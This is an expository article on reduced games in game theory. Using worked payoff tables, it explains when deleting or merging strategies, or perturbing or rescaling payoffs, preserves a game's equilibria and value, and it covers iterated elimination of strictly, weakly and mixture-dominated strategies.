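# Reduced games: when a simplified game keeps the equilibria and value of the original

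## What is a reduced game, and why would anyone want one?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. A reduced game is a smaller game made to stand in for a larger one by deleting options, merging them, or cutting the number of participants. Economists, computer scientists and psychologists all work with reduced games, often without using the name. The smaller game may have a different solution from the larger one, and no one can tell this from the smaller game alone.

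### Players, strategies and equilibria

A game in strategic form consists of a list of players, a list of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan, which in a turn-based game such as poker fixes a move for every situation the player might face. The whole game can therefore be represented as one simultaneous choice of plans. Raghavan, in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, calls these "master plans" and warns that rewriting a game this way can lose information about the original.

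Matching Pennies is about the smallest game worth studying. Two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails. If the coins match, player 1 wins one unit from player 2; if they differ, player 2 wins one unit from player 1. The payoffs to player 1 are:

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1 | 1 |

A best reply is a strategy that earns at least as much as any other against the opponents' strategies. Player 1's best reply is to match player 2's coin, and player 2's best reply is to show the opposite of player 1's coin, so one of them would always rather have chosen differently. The solution is to be unpredictable. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's strategies, and its support is the set of strategies that get positive probability. If player 1 shows heads with probability *p*, player 1's average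 payoff is 2*p* − 1 against heads and 1 − 2*p* against tails. These add up to zero, so the worse of them is negative unless *p* is exactly one half.

When both players mix half and half, each earns 0 on average whatever they switch to, so neither can gain by changing alone. A choice of strategies with this property, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one if players may mix.

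Matching Pennies is also a zero-sum game: one player's gain is the other's loss. For two-player zero-sum games, John von Neumann had proved a stronger result in 1928, the minimax theorem. It states that each such game has a single number, its value, such that player 1 has a mixed strategy that earns at least that much on average whatever player 2 does, and player 2 has one that keeps player 1's average to at most that much whatever player 1 does. Strategies with these guarantees are called optimal. In Matching Pennies the value is 0, and the half-and-half mixture is each player's only optimal strategy. An equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is a pair of optimal strategies, so all its equilibria pay the same. In other games, players can do badly if they follow different equilibria. Two friends who want to meet, and would be equally happy at the station or the café, have an equilibrium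 at each place, but they get nothing if one goes to the station and the other to the café.

### Three ways to shrink a game

The simplest way to shrink a game is to delete strategies and leave the remaining payoffs unchanged, which gives a restricted game. If player 1 can no longer show tails in Matching Pennies, they must show heads, so player 2 always shows tails and the value drops from 0 to −1.

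Merging keeps the strategies but combines them into one. Player 1's heads and tails, for example, might become "toss a fair coin and show what comes up", whose payoff in each column is the average of the two rows. That average is 0 in both columns, so the game keeps its value, but only because the coin is fair.

An analyst can also reduce the number of players by dropping some of them or by letting one represent a group that must act together.

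Whichever method is used, the reduction needs a rule for mapping back, which turns a strategy of the reduced game into a strategy of the original. After a deletion the rule is trivial: play the same mixture and give the missing strategies probability zero. After a merger it divides the probability of the new strategy among the old ones in the proportions that the coin or other random device fixes. (Cooperative game theory, which studies how coalitions share what they earn together, uses "reduced game" for something else, the game that remains among some players once the others have left with agreed shares.)

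### The computing motive

How much work a smaller game saves depends on what makes the larger one hard to solve. Two-player zero-sum games are hard to solve almost entirely because of their size. Raghavan explains that solving such a game is a linear program, which means maximizing a quantity under constraints that only add up the unknowns and multiply them by fixed numbers. The unknowns are player 1's probabilities and a number *v*, and the goal is to find the largest *v* for which some mixture earns at least *v* against every column of the payoff matrix. In Matching Pennies the constraints are 2*p* − 1 ≥ *v* and 1 − 2*p* ≥ *v*. Adding them gives 0 ≥ 2*v*, so *v* is at most 0, and it reaches 0 at *p* = ½.

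Efficient methods for linear programs have existed for decades, but their guaranteed number of arithmetic steps grew with the number of digits in the data as well as with the size of the problem. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts removing the dependence on digits among the two big open problems in optimization. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a solution, an algorithm whose step count depends only on the number of unknowns and constraints. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, lists it with other advances in linear programming from the same week. The remaining obstacle for a solver that works from the payoff matrix is therefore the size of that matrix.

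A game's matrix grows fast because a plan must include a choice for every situation a player could face, so the numbers of choices multiply. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) is an early demonstration. It replaces the 2,598,960 possible poker hands with three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3, which makes the game small enough to solve by hand. Each player puts in one unit and draws a card, then can only bet one more unit or pass. The first player has three sensible ways to play any given card and the second player has four. A plan must cover all three cards, so the first player has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 plans and the second has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. With thirteen cards and the same betting rules, they would have about 1.6 million and 67 million plans, and the matrix would have more than a hundred trillion entries.

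Kuhn reduced poker twice, and the second reduction deserves much more trust than the first. He first cut the pack to three cards, which he wrote served only to bring the numbers "within a reasonable range". This produced a different game that he said retains many features of poker, such as bluffing, but he gave no theorem connecting its solution to that of real poker. He then simplified the three-card game by removing plans that no sensible player would use, such as folding a 3 when facing a bet or calling a bet with a 1. This reduced the matrix from 27 by 64 to 8 by 4 and left the value unchanged, at exactly −1/18 of a unit for the player who acts first.

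When a game has many players, just filling in its payoff table can be impractical. Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012), in *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, study games whose payoffs come from computer simulation, so each combination of strategies needs at least one run. They mostly assume symmetry, meaning that every player has the same strategies and payoffs depend only on how many players choose each one. With *N* players and *S* strategies, the number of combinations is then the number of ways to choose *N* things from *N* + *S* − 1. For 15 players and 15 strategies, that is more than 77 million combinations, which would take over two years to simulate at one second per run. Without symmetry there would be 15 to the power 15, or over 400 quadrillion. Smaller studies have the same problem. In one simulated market with 20 traders, three trading strategies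 gave 231 combinations, which the researchers could simulate, but a fourth strategy would have added 1,540 more.

Outside zero-sum games, even a complete table may not help much. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in a large family of search problems that always have answers but have no known fast general method. The same is true of finding a close approximation, called an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) builds on a theorem that finding a 1/*r*-equilibrium is PPAD-complete in two-player games with *r* strategies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1.

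Accepting an approximate equilibrium helps only somewhat. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, report that the best fast method for two players guarantees an ε of about 0.31, so a player might still gain nearly a third of the payoff range by switching strategies. The known guarantees get worse as players are added. Deng and colleagues show that if the basic PPAD problem takes close to exponential time, which is a standard assumption, fast algorithms cannot guarantee any single ε below 1 for every fixed number of players. An ε of 1 is worthless, since any choice of strategies achieves it. Two 2026 preprints, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic's model Claude, report refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a better-known relative of this assumption, but Deng and colleagues point out that the PPAD version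 already allows for speedups of the reported size.

Reducing a two-player game can make it much faster to find an equilibrium. One simple exact method goes through pairs of supports, one for each player's mixed strategy, until a pair works. For each pair, finding the probabilities is a linear problem. With 20 strategies a side, there are about 1.1 trillion pairs. If ten strategies on each side can be removed without changing the equilibria, about a million pairs remain.

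### The modelling motive

The other reason to shrink a game is to model how people decide, since they do not work through every option either. A commuter with forty possible routes to work weighs up two or three, and a poker player thinks of "a weak pair" where the rules distinguish dozens of hands. Decision-making under such limits of attention, memory, time or computing power is usually called bounded rationality. A reduced game represents these limits by leaving out the strategies a player never considers and merging the situations a player treats alike. Its equilibrium is then a prediction of how such players behave.

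Liu (2017), in *A Note on Gale, Kuhn, and Tucker's Reductions of Zero-Sum Games*, calls shrinking a game without changing its equilibria, value and optimal strategies "desirable from the viewpoint of computation and modelling players' bounded rationality". The computational benefit is hard to dispute, but a model of limited players should not always have the same solution as the original game. If commuters overlook a good route, a reduced game without that route ought to have a different equilibrium from the full one, and that difference is the mistake the model is meant to predict. The modeller still has to know what the reduction changed in order to tell whether a prediction comes from the players' limits or from a careless choice of what to leave out.

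### What to ask of a reduction

A small guessing game, which Raghavan takes from an older textbook, shows what can go wrong. Player 1 picks a card numbered 1, 2 or 3. Player 2 guesses until the guess is right, hearing "high" or "low" after each miss, and pays one unit per guess. Player 2 has five plans, leaving aside obviously bad ones. The table gives what player 2 pays. "1-3-2" means guessing 1, then 3, then 2, stopping when right.

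| | 1-2-3 | 1-3-2 | 2 first | 3-1-2 | 3-2-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Card 1** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Card 2** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Card 3** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The value is 9/5. Player 1 picks the three cards with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. Player 2 opens with 2 with probability 3/5 and uses 1-3-2 and 3-1-2 with probability 1/5 each. This is the only equilibrium. Player 2 never counts up or counts down in it, because either plan would lose an average of 2 against player 1's mixture, more than the 9/5 player 2 loses in equilibrium. Deleting both plans leaves a game with the same value and the same single equilibrium.

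If we delete "2 first" instead, player 1 can be sure of at least 2 units by picking card 2 every time, and player 2 can hold the average payment to 2 by counting up half the time and down the other half. These strategies form an equilibrium of the restricted game, but in the original, player 2 would respond by guessing 2 first and pay only 1 unit. The first thing to check in any reduction is therefore whether it creates false equilibria, which are no longer equilibria when mapped back to the original game. We should also check whether it loses true ones, as this deletion does because the original equilibrium relies on the deleted plan.

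The third question is whether the value changes. Here it rises from 9/5 to 2. If player 1 relied on the smaller game, they would expect 2 units from a strategy that guarantees only 1 in the original.

The last question is which optimal strategies remain. It needs a separate answer because a reduction can preserve the value but remove some optimal strategies. Kuhn saw this danger in his own poker game. He removed weakly dominated plans, meaning that for each one some other plan never did worse and sometimes did better. Removing them could not change the value, and any optimal strategy of the smaller matrix had to be optimal in the full game, but a weakly dominated plan can still belong to another optimal mixture. Kuhn had to compare the removed plans with the second player's optimal play to show that none of them belonged to an optimal mixture in this game.

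## When does solving the smaller game solve the larger one?

An analyst can check whether an equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original without solving the original game. This involves mapping the equilibrium back to the original game and calculating what each player could earn there by switching strategies.

### The general test

Let *E* be an equilibrium of the reduced game, and let *M* be the strategies of the original that *E* maps back to. *M* is an equilibrium of the original if two conditions hold:

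1. Each player earns the same at *M* as at *E*.
2. For every strategy a player could switch to in the original while the others stay at *M*, the reduced game has a strategy that pays the player at least as much while the others stay at *E*. The player's own strategy in *E* counts.

To prove this, suppose a player earns *a* at *M* and could earn *b* by switching to an unmixed strategy. By condition 2, some strategy in the reduced game earns the player *b′*, which is at least *b*. Since *E* is an equilibrium, *b′* cannot be more than the player earns at *E*, which is *a* by condition 1. So *b* ≤ *b′* ≤ *a*, and the player gains nothing by switching. Checking unmixed strategies is enough because a mixture earns a weighted average of what its strategies earn, which cannot exceed the largest of those amounts.

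When condition 1 holds, *M* can be an equilibrium only if condition 2 also holds. At an equilibrium, no switch gives the player more than *a*, and the player gets *a* in the reduced game by staying at *E*.

The test is short for a restricted game. Deleting strategies doesn't change the remaining payoffs, so condition 1 holds automatically, and each remaining strategy matches itself. We only have to check that no player could get a higher payoff by switching to a deleted strategy while the others play their equilibrium strategies. Suppose a two-player game has 1,000 strategies per player and we have solved a restricted version with ten per player. The check takes 1,980 averages of ten numbers each, one for each deleted strategy, while the full payoff table has a million entries.

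Mergers meet condition 1 but can still fail the test because of condition 2. Liu notes that mapping a merged strategy back leaves player 1's payoffs unchanged against anything player 2 does, which satisfies condition 1. But suppose player 1's heads and tails in Matching Pennies are merged into a single coin toss. Both columns then pay 0, so the merged game has an equilibrium in which player 2 always shows heads. This is not an equilibrium of the original game, where player 1 would respond by always showing heads. The merged game still has the right value and the right strategy for player 1.

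The test applies to each equilibrium separately, so a reduced game can pass it at one and fail it at another. Suppose the two friends each get 1 if they meet at the station or the café, and the first friend can also go to a bookshop, which gives that friend 2 if the other is at the café and 0 otherwise. Without the bookshop, meeting at either place is an equilibrium of the reduced game. Meeting at the station passes the test, because the first friend would get 0 by switching to the bookshop. Meeting at the café fails, because the first friend would get 2 by switching.

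Deleting strategies from a game removes exactly the equilibria that use a deleted strategy. The others survive because players in the restricted game have fewer strategies to switch to. Finding out whether any equilibria are lost can be far harder than running the test. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets* (Tewolde and Conitzer, 2024) cites a proof by Du that deciding whether two two-player games have the same equilibria is co-NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has no solution.

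### A three-by-three example

In this zero-sum game the numbers are player 1's payoffs, player 1 chooses the row, and player 2 wants the result to be low.

| | c1 | c2 | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **r1** | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| **r2** | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| **r3** | 2 | −3 | 5 |

The usual first step is to delete dominated strategies, but this game has none, even if we allow domination by mixtures. Row r2 has the highest payoff in column c2 and r3 has the highest in c1, so no mixture of the other rows can match them there. A mixture of r2 and r3 would have to use r3 at least two thirds of the time to match r1 in c1 and r2 at least half the time to match it in c2, which is impossible. No column is dominated either. Player 2 loses least against r1 by playing c2 and least against r2 by playing c3, and no mixture of c2 and c3 keeps the loss as low as c1 does against both r1 and r2.

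Keeping only r1, r2, c1 and c2 leaves Matching Pennies, which has value 0 and a half-and-half equilibrium mixture for each player. Against player 2's mixture, the deleted row r3 gives player 1 an average of ½ × 2 + ½ × (−3) = −0.5, which is less than 0. Against player 1's mixture, player 2 would lose an average of ½ × 3 + ½ × (−2) = 0.5 by playing the deleted column c3, which is more than 0. Neither player gains by switching, so the equilibrium of the small game is also an equilibrium of the full game, and the full game has value 0.

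This restricted game also keeps every equilibrium of the original. An optimal strategy for player 1 must earn at least 0 in both c1 and c2. The payoffs in those two columns sum to 0 for r1, 0 for r2 and −1 for r3, so any use of r3 would push player 1's payoff in one of the columns below 0. Without r3, player 1 has to mix r1 and r2 equally. Summing over rows r1 and r2 rules out c3 for player 2 in the same way.

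Row r3 has the largest payoffs in the table and is the best reply to both c1 and c3. Deleting it is safe only because player 2 chooses c2 half the time. We learn that from a solution, so the test is useful for checking a choice of strategies but not for finding one. Methods that build up the right subset by repeated solving and checking come later. If the payoffs in r3 and c3 were rough estimates, the margins are wide enough that errors smaller than 0.5 could not make either strategy profitable.

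### Which way the value moves

In a two-player zero-sum game, deleting rows cannot raise the value, and deleting columns cannot lower it. Player 1's optimal strategy in a game with some rows missing is still available in the original, where it earns the same against every column, so the original value is at least as high. The same argument for player 2 covers columns. Merging player 1's strategies also cannot raise the value, because it limits the mixtures that player 1 can use.

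The next table gives the value of the three-by-three game after each possible deletion of one row, one column, or one of each.

| | No column deleted | Without c1 | Without c2 | Without c3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No row deleted** | 0 | 1/7 | 2 | 0 |
| **Without r1** | −1/7 | −1/11 | 2 | −1/7 |
| **Without r2** | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Without r3** | 0 | 1/7 | 1 | 0 |

Without r2, player 1 has no good reply to c2, so player 2 always chooses c2 and the value is −1. Without c2, player 1 always chooses r3 and c1 is a best reply for player 2, so the value is 2. When both players lose a strategy, the value can rise or fall. It is 2 without r2 and c2, and −1 without r2 and c3.

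A reduced game with a value close to the original's is poor evidence that the reduction has worked. Deleting r1 and c1 gives a game with value −1/11, close to the original value of 0. Player 2's optimal strategy in the reduced game is to play c2 with probability 7/11 and c3 with probability 4/11. If player 2 uses it in the original game, player 1 can play r1, and player 2 then loses 5/11 per game on average instead of winning the expected 1/11.

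A failed check still gives bounds on the true value. In the game without r2, the solution is r1 against c2. In the full game, r1 guarantees player 1 at least −1, and player 1 can't earn more than 1 against c2, so the true value lies between −1 and 1. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, used bounds like these to decide when to stop enlarging a restricted game about a robot that tries to avoid hidden sensors.

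Outside zero-sum games, losing a strategy can help the player who loses it. Tewolde and Conitzer discuss the Quality game, in which a seller offers good or bad service and a customer decides whether to buy.

| | Buy | Don't buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Good service** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Bad service** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The seller gets more from bad service whatever the customer does, so the customer does not buy and each gets 1. If we delete bad service, the customer buys and each gets 2. This is not an equilibrium of the original game, because the seller would switch to bad service and get 3. A seller who had really given up the option, for instance by signing a contract, would get 2 instead of 1.

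### When the payoffs are only roughly right

Many reductions also distort payoffs. An analyst may round them, estimate them from simulations, or assign one payoff to a group of outcomes whose payoffs differ slightly. Suppose the reduced game keeps every strategy but each payoff is off by at most δ. Then an equilibrium of the reduced game is a 2δ-equilibrium of the original, meaning no player can gain more than 2δ by switching strategies.

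The proof repeats the earlier comparison but allows an error of δ in each of the two payoffs compared. A mixed strategy's payoff is an average of payoffs in the table, so its error is also at most δ. If the true payoff from switching is *b*, the payoff from switching in the reduced game is at least *b* − δ. The players are in equilibrium in that game, so staying also earns the player at least *b* − δ there. The true payoff from staying can be lower by another δ, so it is at least *b* − 2δ, and switching gains at most 2δ.

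A player can lose the full 2δ. Suppose two options have true payoffs of 0 and 0.2, and the reduced game lists both as 0.1. Every payoff is then off by δ = 0.1, and a player who relies on the reduced game may choose the first option and get 0.2 less than the second would give.

If every payoff in the reduced table is within δ of the true payoff, the values of the reduced and original zero-sum games differ by at most δ. Let the reduced game have value *v*. Player 1's optimal strategy in the reduced game earns at least *v* against every column according to the reduced table, so its true payoff is at least *v* − δ. By the same reasoning, player 2's optimal strategy holds player 1 to at most *v* + δ. The true value therefore lies between *v* − δ and *v* + δ.

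In other games, equilibrium payoffs can change by much more than δ. For example, two neighbours can each do the other a favour, which lowers the giver's payoff by 0.01 and raises the recipient's by 1. Rounding the 0.01 down to 0 changes no payoff by more than 0.01. In the rounded game, doing each other the favour is an equilibrium that gives each neighbour 1. In the true game, each neighbour gains 0.01 by not doing the favour, so the only equilibrium has no favours and gives each of them 0. The 2δ bound still holds, since neither neighbour gains more than 0.02 by switching, but strategies that are close to equilibrium in this sense can give very different payoffs from any exact equilibrium.

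*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) proves the bound in both directions. A γ-equilibrium of either game is a (2δ + γ)-equilibrium of the other. Every exact equilibrium of the original is therefore a 2δ-equilibrium of the reduced game, so an analyst who finds all the 2δ-equilibria of the reduced game will not miss any exact equilibrium of the original. Every equilibrium found this way is at worst a 4δ-equilibrium of the original. An analyst who looks only for exact equilibria of the reduced game may miss some of the original's, because tiny changes in payoffs can create or destroy exact equilibria.

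When payoffs come from a random simulation, the analyst can choose δ by choosing how many times to run it. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) gives *w*² ln(2*n*/*q*) / (2δ²) as a sufficient number of runs for each combination of strategies, where *w* is the width of the payoff range, *n* is the number of payoffs to estimate, and *q* is the accepted chance that any estimate is off by more than δ. A game between two players with 15 strategies each has 225 combinations and 450 payoffs. If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and *q* is 0.05, then 1,960 runs per combination, or 441,000 in all, are enough for δ = 0.05. If every estimate is within that δ, any equilibrium of the estimated game is a 0.1-equilibrium of the simulated one. Halving δ would take four times as many runs.

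None of these runs reduces the error from leaving strategies out. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, prove the 2δ bound for games whose strategies are broad styles of play, such as "aggressive", "tight" and "passive" in poker, with payoffs estimated from records of play. The bound covers only switches between listed styles, so a player who adopts an unlisted style could gain much more than 2δ. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) extends the bound from a restricted, estimated game to the full one, but its proof explicitly requires each player's best reply in the full game to be among the strategies kept, which is condition 2 of the general test.

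### Which changes to payoffs are harmless

Some changes to payoffs, however large, don't affect any equilibrium. In an example from Tewolde's 2021 preprint, *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, player 1's best replies stay the same if we multiply all of player 1's payoffs by 5, or add 10 dollars to them whenever player 2 uses a particular strategy. In general, equilibria stay the same under a positive affine transformation, which multiplies each player's payoffs by a positive number and adds a term that depends only on what the others choose.

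Multiplying player 1's payoffs by a positive number and adding a term that depends only on the other players' choices does not change how player 1 ranks strategies. When two of player 1's strategies face the same choice by everyone else, the added term is identical for both and cancels from the difference between them, while the multiplication changes the size of that difference but not its sign. If the others mix, the added term becomes an average that player 1 still cannot influence. Condition 1 of the general test can therefore be relaxed, so that payoffs in the reduced game only have to match those of the original after a change of this kind.

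The term added to a player's payoffs must not depend on that player's own choice, and this rule is easy to break by accident in a zero-sum game. Suppose player 1 gets an extra 10 in Matching Pennies whenever player 2 shows heads. If an outsider pays the 10, the half-and-half mixtures are still the only equilibrium, and player 1's average payoff rises from 0 to 5. If player 2 pays it, the term added to player 2's payoffs depends on player 2's own choice. Player 2 then always shows tails, player 1 matches it, and the value is 1.

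The version with an outsider is no longer zero-sum, but we can solve it as if it were. Tewolde and Conitzer point out that a computer can quickly check whether any two-player game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game and, if so, find an equilibrium by solving that zero-sum game. This avoids the harder problem of computing equilibria in general games.

A change that preserves the optimal strategies can still alter the value. If we double player 1's payoffs in the three-by-three game and add 1, with player 2 paying the difference, the optimal strategies stay the same but the value rises from 0 to 1. An analyst who rescales a game has to undo the rescaling before quoting the original game's value.

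Comparisons of total payoffs can change even more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Subtracting 3 from each player's payoff whenever the other cooperates leaves this equilibrium unchanged. But mutual cooperation now gives each player −1, while mutual defection still gives each 1, so both prefer mutual defection.

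| | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, −1 |
| **Only player 1 cooperates** | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Only player 2 cooperates** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Both defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Both players still defect, but mutual defection is now the best outcome for both, so the dilemma is gone. Candogan and colleagues (2010) prove in *Flows and Decompositions of Games* that, in any game, adding terms to the players' payoffs that depend only on the others' choices can make the pure-strategy equilibria coincide exactly with the Pareto optimal outcomes, where no player can be made better off without hurting another. A reduced game with the right equilibria may therefore be useless for judging whether those equilibria are good for the players.

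Tewolde's main theorem covers transformations that keep the same players and strategies, in games with at least two players and at least two strategies each. A player's new payoff at each combination of strategies must depend only on that player's old payoff at that combination. The function relating the two payoffs may differ from one combination to the next and need not be continuous. Among these transformations, only positive affine ones can keep the set of Nash equilibria the same in every game of that size. The theorem also holds with "best replies" in place of "Nash equilibria".

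The proof first applies the transformation to a game in which every payoff is the same number. Every choice of strategies is an equilibrium of that game and must remain one. A player's transformed payoff therefore cannot depend on that player's own strategy, or the player would prefer some strategies to others. The proof then takes any payoffs for one player and gives everyone else a constant payoff. The equilibria are exactly the strategy choices in which that one player makes a best reply, so a transformation that keeps equilibria must also keep best replies.

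The last step uses an opponent who tosses a coin between two choices. If strategy A earns more than strategy B against the first choice and less against the second, player 1 prefers A when the gain is larger than the loss. To preserve every such comparison, the transformation must turn equal payoff differences into equal differences, wherever they lie on the scale and whatever the opponents choose. An increasing function with this property is a straight line, and its slope must be the same for every choice the opponents make.

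The theorem requires the transformation to change each payoff without using the others and to work for every game, and both restrictions matter. Tewolde and Conitzer describe a procedure that uses the whole table to find strictly dominated strategies, then replaces their payoffs with very low ones. It never changes the equilibria, because no equilibrium uses a strictly dominated strategy, but it can change best replies. The Quality game shows how this can happen. It is the Prisoner's Dilemma with player 2's payoff for defecting alone lowered from 3 to 1. Both games have the same single equilibrium, but player 2's best reply to player 1's first strategy is different.

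An analyst who cares about only one game also has more freedom to change its payoffs. As Morris and Ui (2004) observe in *Best Response Equivalence*, an argument that concerns only equilibria requires only that the two games have the same best replies. Tewolde and Conitzer take an example from a 1996 paper by a different Liu from the one cited above. Player 1 has three strategies, with payoffs (6, 0), (0, 6) and (4, 4) against player 2's two columns. Changing the second strategy's payoffs to (2, 5) does not alter player 1's best reply to any mixture. The third strategy is still best when player 2 uses the first column between one third and two thirds of the time, and the other two are best on either side of that range. No positive affine transformation could produce this change, because in the first column the gap between the second and third strategies halves, from 4 to 2, while the gap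 between the first and third remains 2.

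## Which strategies can be deleted, and how much does that shrink a game?

The general test requires solving the smaller game first. Some deletions are safe without solving either game, because the deleted strategy is worse than one that stays. A strategy strictly dominates another if it earns the player more whatever the others do. It weakly dominates another if it never earns less and sometimes earns more. Kuhn used weak dominance to shrink his poker game.

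### Strict dominance

*Some games reduce to smaller games* (Anstee, 2020) gives a zero-sum game in which deleting strategies accounts for most of the reduction. The numbers are player 1's payoffs.

| | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | c5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **r1** | −2 | 3 | 0 | −6 | −3 |
| **r2** | 0 | −4 | 9 | −2 | 1 |
| **r3** | 6 | −2 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| **r4** | 7 | −3 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

Player 2 wants low numbers and always does better with c4 than with c1 or c3, so we can delete c1 and c3. At the start no row dominates another. For example, r2 gives a higher payoff than r3 in c3, and r4 gives a higher payoff than r3 in c1. After we delete those columns, r3 is better than r2 and r4 in every remaining column, so we can delete r2 and r4. Column c5 was better for player 2 than c4 only against r4, so c4 now dominates c5.

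This leaves r1 and r3 against c2 and c4. Player 1 optimally plays r1 with probability 2/5 and r3 with probability 3/5. Player 2 optimally plays c2 with probability 2/3 and c4 with probability 1/3, and the value is 0. Each deletion removed a strictly dominated strategy, so these are also the only optimal strategies of the original game.

To see why, suppose *d* strictly dominates *s*. If a player used *s* with positive probability in an equilibrium, they could earn more by moving that probability to *d*, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium. No equilibrium uses *s*, so deleting it removes no equilibria. Deleting *s* also creates no equilibria. An equilibrium of the smaller game could fail in the original only if the player gained by switching to *s*. But switching to *d* would pay even more, and that switch was already unprofitable in the smaller game. Each deletion therefore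 leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, and so does any series of deletions.

The order of deletion does not matter either. Suppose Ann and Bob each keep deleting strictly dominated strategies from the same game until none remain, and they end up with different games. Then one of them, say Ann, deleted a strategy that Bob kept. Let *s* be the first such strategy in Ann's order.

When Ann deleted *s*, some strategy *d* beat it against everything the opponents still had in her game. Bob had also deleted everything that Ann deleted before *s*, so *d* also beats *s* against everything the opponents have in his final game. If Bob deleted *d*, another strategy beat it, and that strategy beats *s* in his final game as well. If Bob deleted that one too, we move to the strategy that beat it, and so on. Bob deleted each of these strategies later than the one before it or not at all, and there are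 finitely many strategies, so we eventually reach one that he kept. It beats *s* in his final game, so he had not finished deleting.

Deleting dominated strategies can create new equilibria when a player has infinitely many strategies. Suppose a player names any number below 1 and receives that amount. Every number is dominated by a larger one, so an analyst could delete all of them except 0.3, which would then be an equilibrium of the smaller game. The original game has no equilibrium, and the analyst could have kept 0.6 instead.

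### Domination by a mixture

A strategy can be deleted even if no single strategy strictly dominates it, as long as a mixture of strategies does. In the example from Tewolde and Conitzer, player 1's three strategies give payoffs of (6, 0), (0, 6) and (4, 4) against player 2's two columns. Suppose the third gave (2, 2) instead. Neither of the first two would dominate it, because it does better than the first in the second column and better than the second in the first column. But a player who tosses a fair coin to choose between the first two gets 3 on average in either column, so this mixture strictly dominates the third strategy. The proofs above still work if *d* is a mixture. In the argument about order, we replace each deleted strategy in the mixture with the strategy or mixture that dominated it.

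A linear program can find such a mixture. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance*, first add a constant to make all payoffs positive. Adding 1 here gives (7, 1), (1, 7) and (3, 3). We then look for weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ on the first two strategies that make their weighted payoff at least as large as the third strategy's in each column, so 7*w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 3 and *w*₁ + 7*w*₂ ≥ 3. The weights don't have to add up to 1, and we make their total as small as possible.

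The smallest total is 3/4, with 3/8 on each strategy. A total below 1 proves domination because all payoffs are positive, so putting the remaining 1/4 on either strategy raises the average above 3 in both columns. Conversely, a mixture that strictly dominates has a higher average payoff in every column, so we can lower its weights slightly and get a total below 1. For the original third strategy, which becomes (5, 5), the smallest total is 5/4, so no mixture dominates it.

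To test whether a strategy is weakly dominated, Conitzer and Sandholm require the weights to add up to 1 and the weighted mixture to do at least as well as the strategy in every column. They then maximize the mixture's total advantage over all columns. The strategy is weakly dominated exactly when that maximum is above zero. With more than two players, the columns are the combinations of the other players' strategies.

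Pauly (2016) notes in *The Computational Complexity of Iterated Elimination of Dominated Strategies* that in two-player games, a strategy is strictly dominated by some mixture exactly when it is not a best reply to any opponent strategy, pure or mixed. Checking only the opponent's pure strategies is not enough. For example, the (4, 4) strategy is a best reply only to mixtures of the two columns, but if the game is zero-sum, deleting it lowers the value from 4 to 3.

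An analyst might save effort by considering only mixtures of two strategies when looking for strategies to delete, but then the order of deletion matters. The next table, adapted from an example by Conitzer and Sandholm, shows player 1's payoffs. Player 2 gets 1 for playing c1 against r1, c2 against r2 or c3 against r4, and 0 otherwise, so no column can ever be deleted.

| | c1 | c2 | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|
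| **r1** | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| **r2** | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| **r3** | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| **r4** | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **r5** | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose an analyst considers only mixtures of at most two rows. An equal mixture of r3 and r4 earns 3 in every column, which beats r5. An equal mixture of r1 and r2 earns 7, 7 and 1, which beats r3. If the analyst deletes r5 first, they can then delete r3. If they delete r3 first, no mixture of two remaining rows beats r5, so r5 stays, even though an equal mixture of r1, r2 and r4 would beat it.

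Raising the limit to three strategies doesn't help. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that deciding whether some order of deletion removes a given strategy is then NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. With no limit, or with single strategies only, the order does not matter and the question is easy.

### Weak dominance

Deleting a weakly dominated strategy also creates no false equilibria. The proof needs only that *d* gives at least as high a payoff as *s*. The proof that no equilibria are lost does not carry over, because moving probability from *s* to *d* gains nothing if the two give equal payoffs against what the opponents actually play.

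The order of deletion can now decide who gets what. In each cell of this table, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
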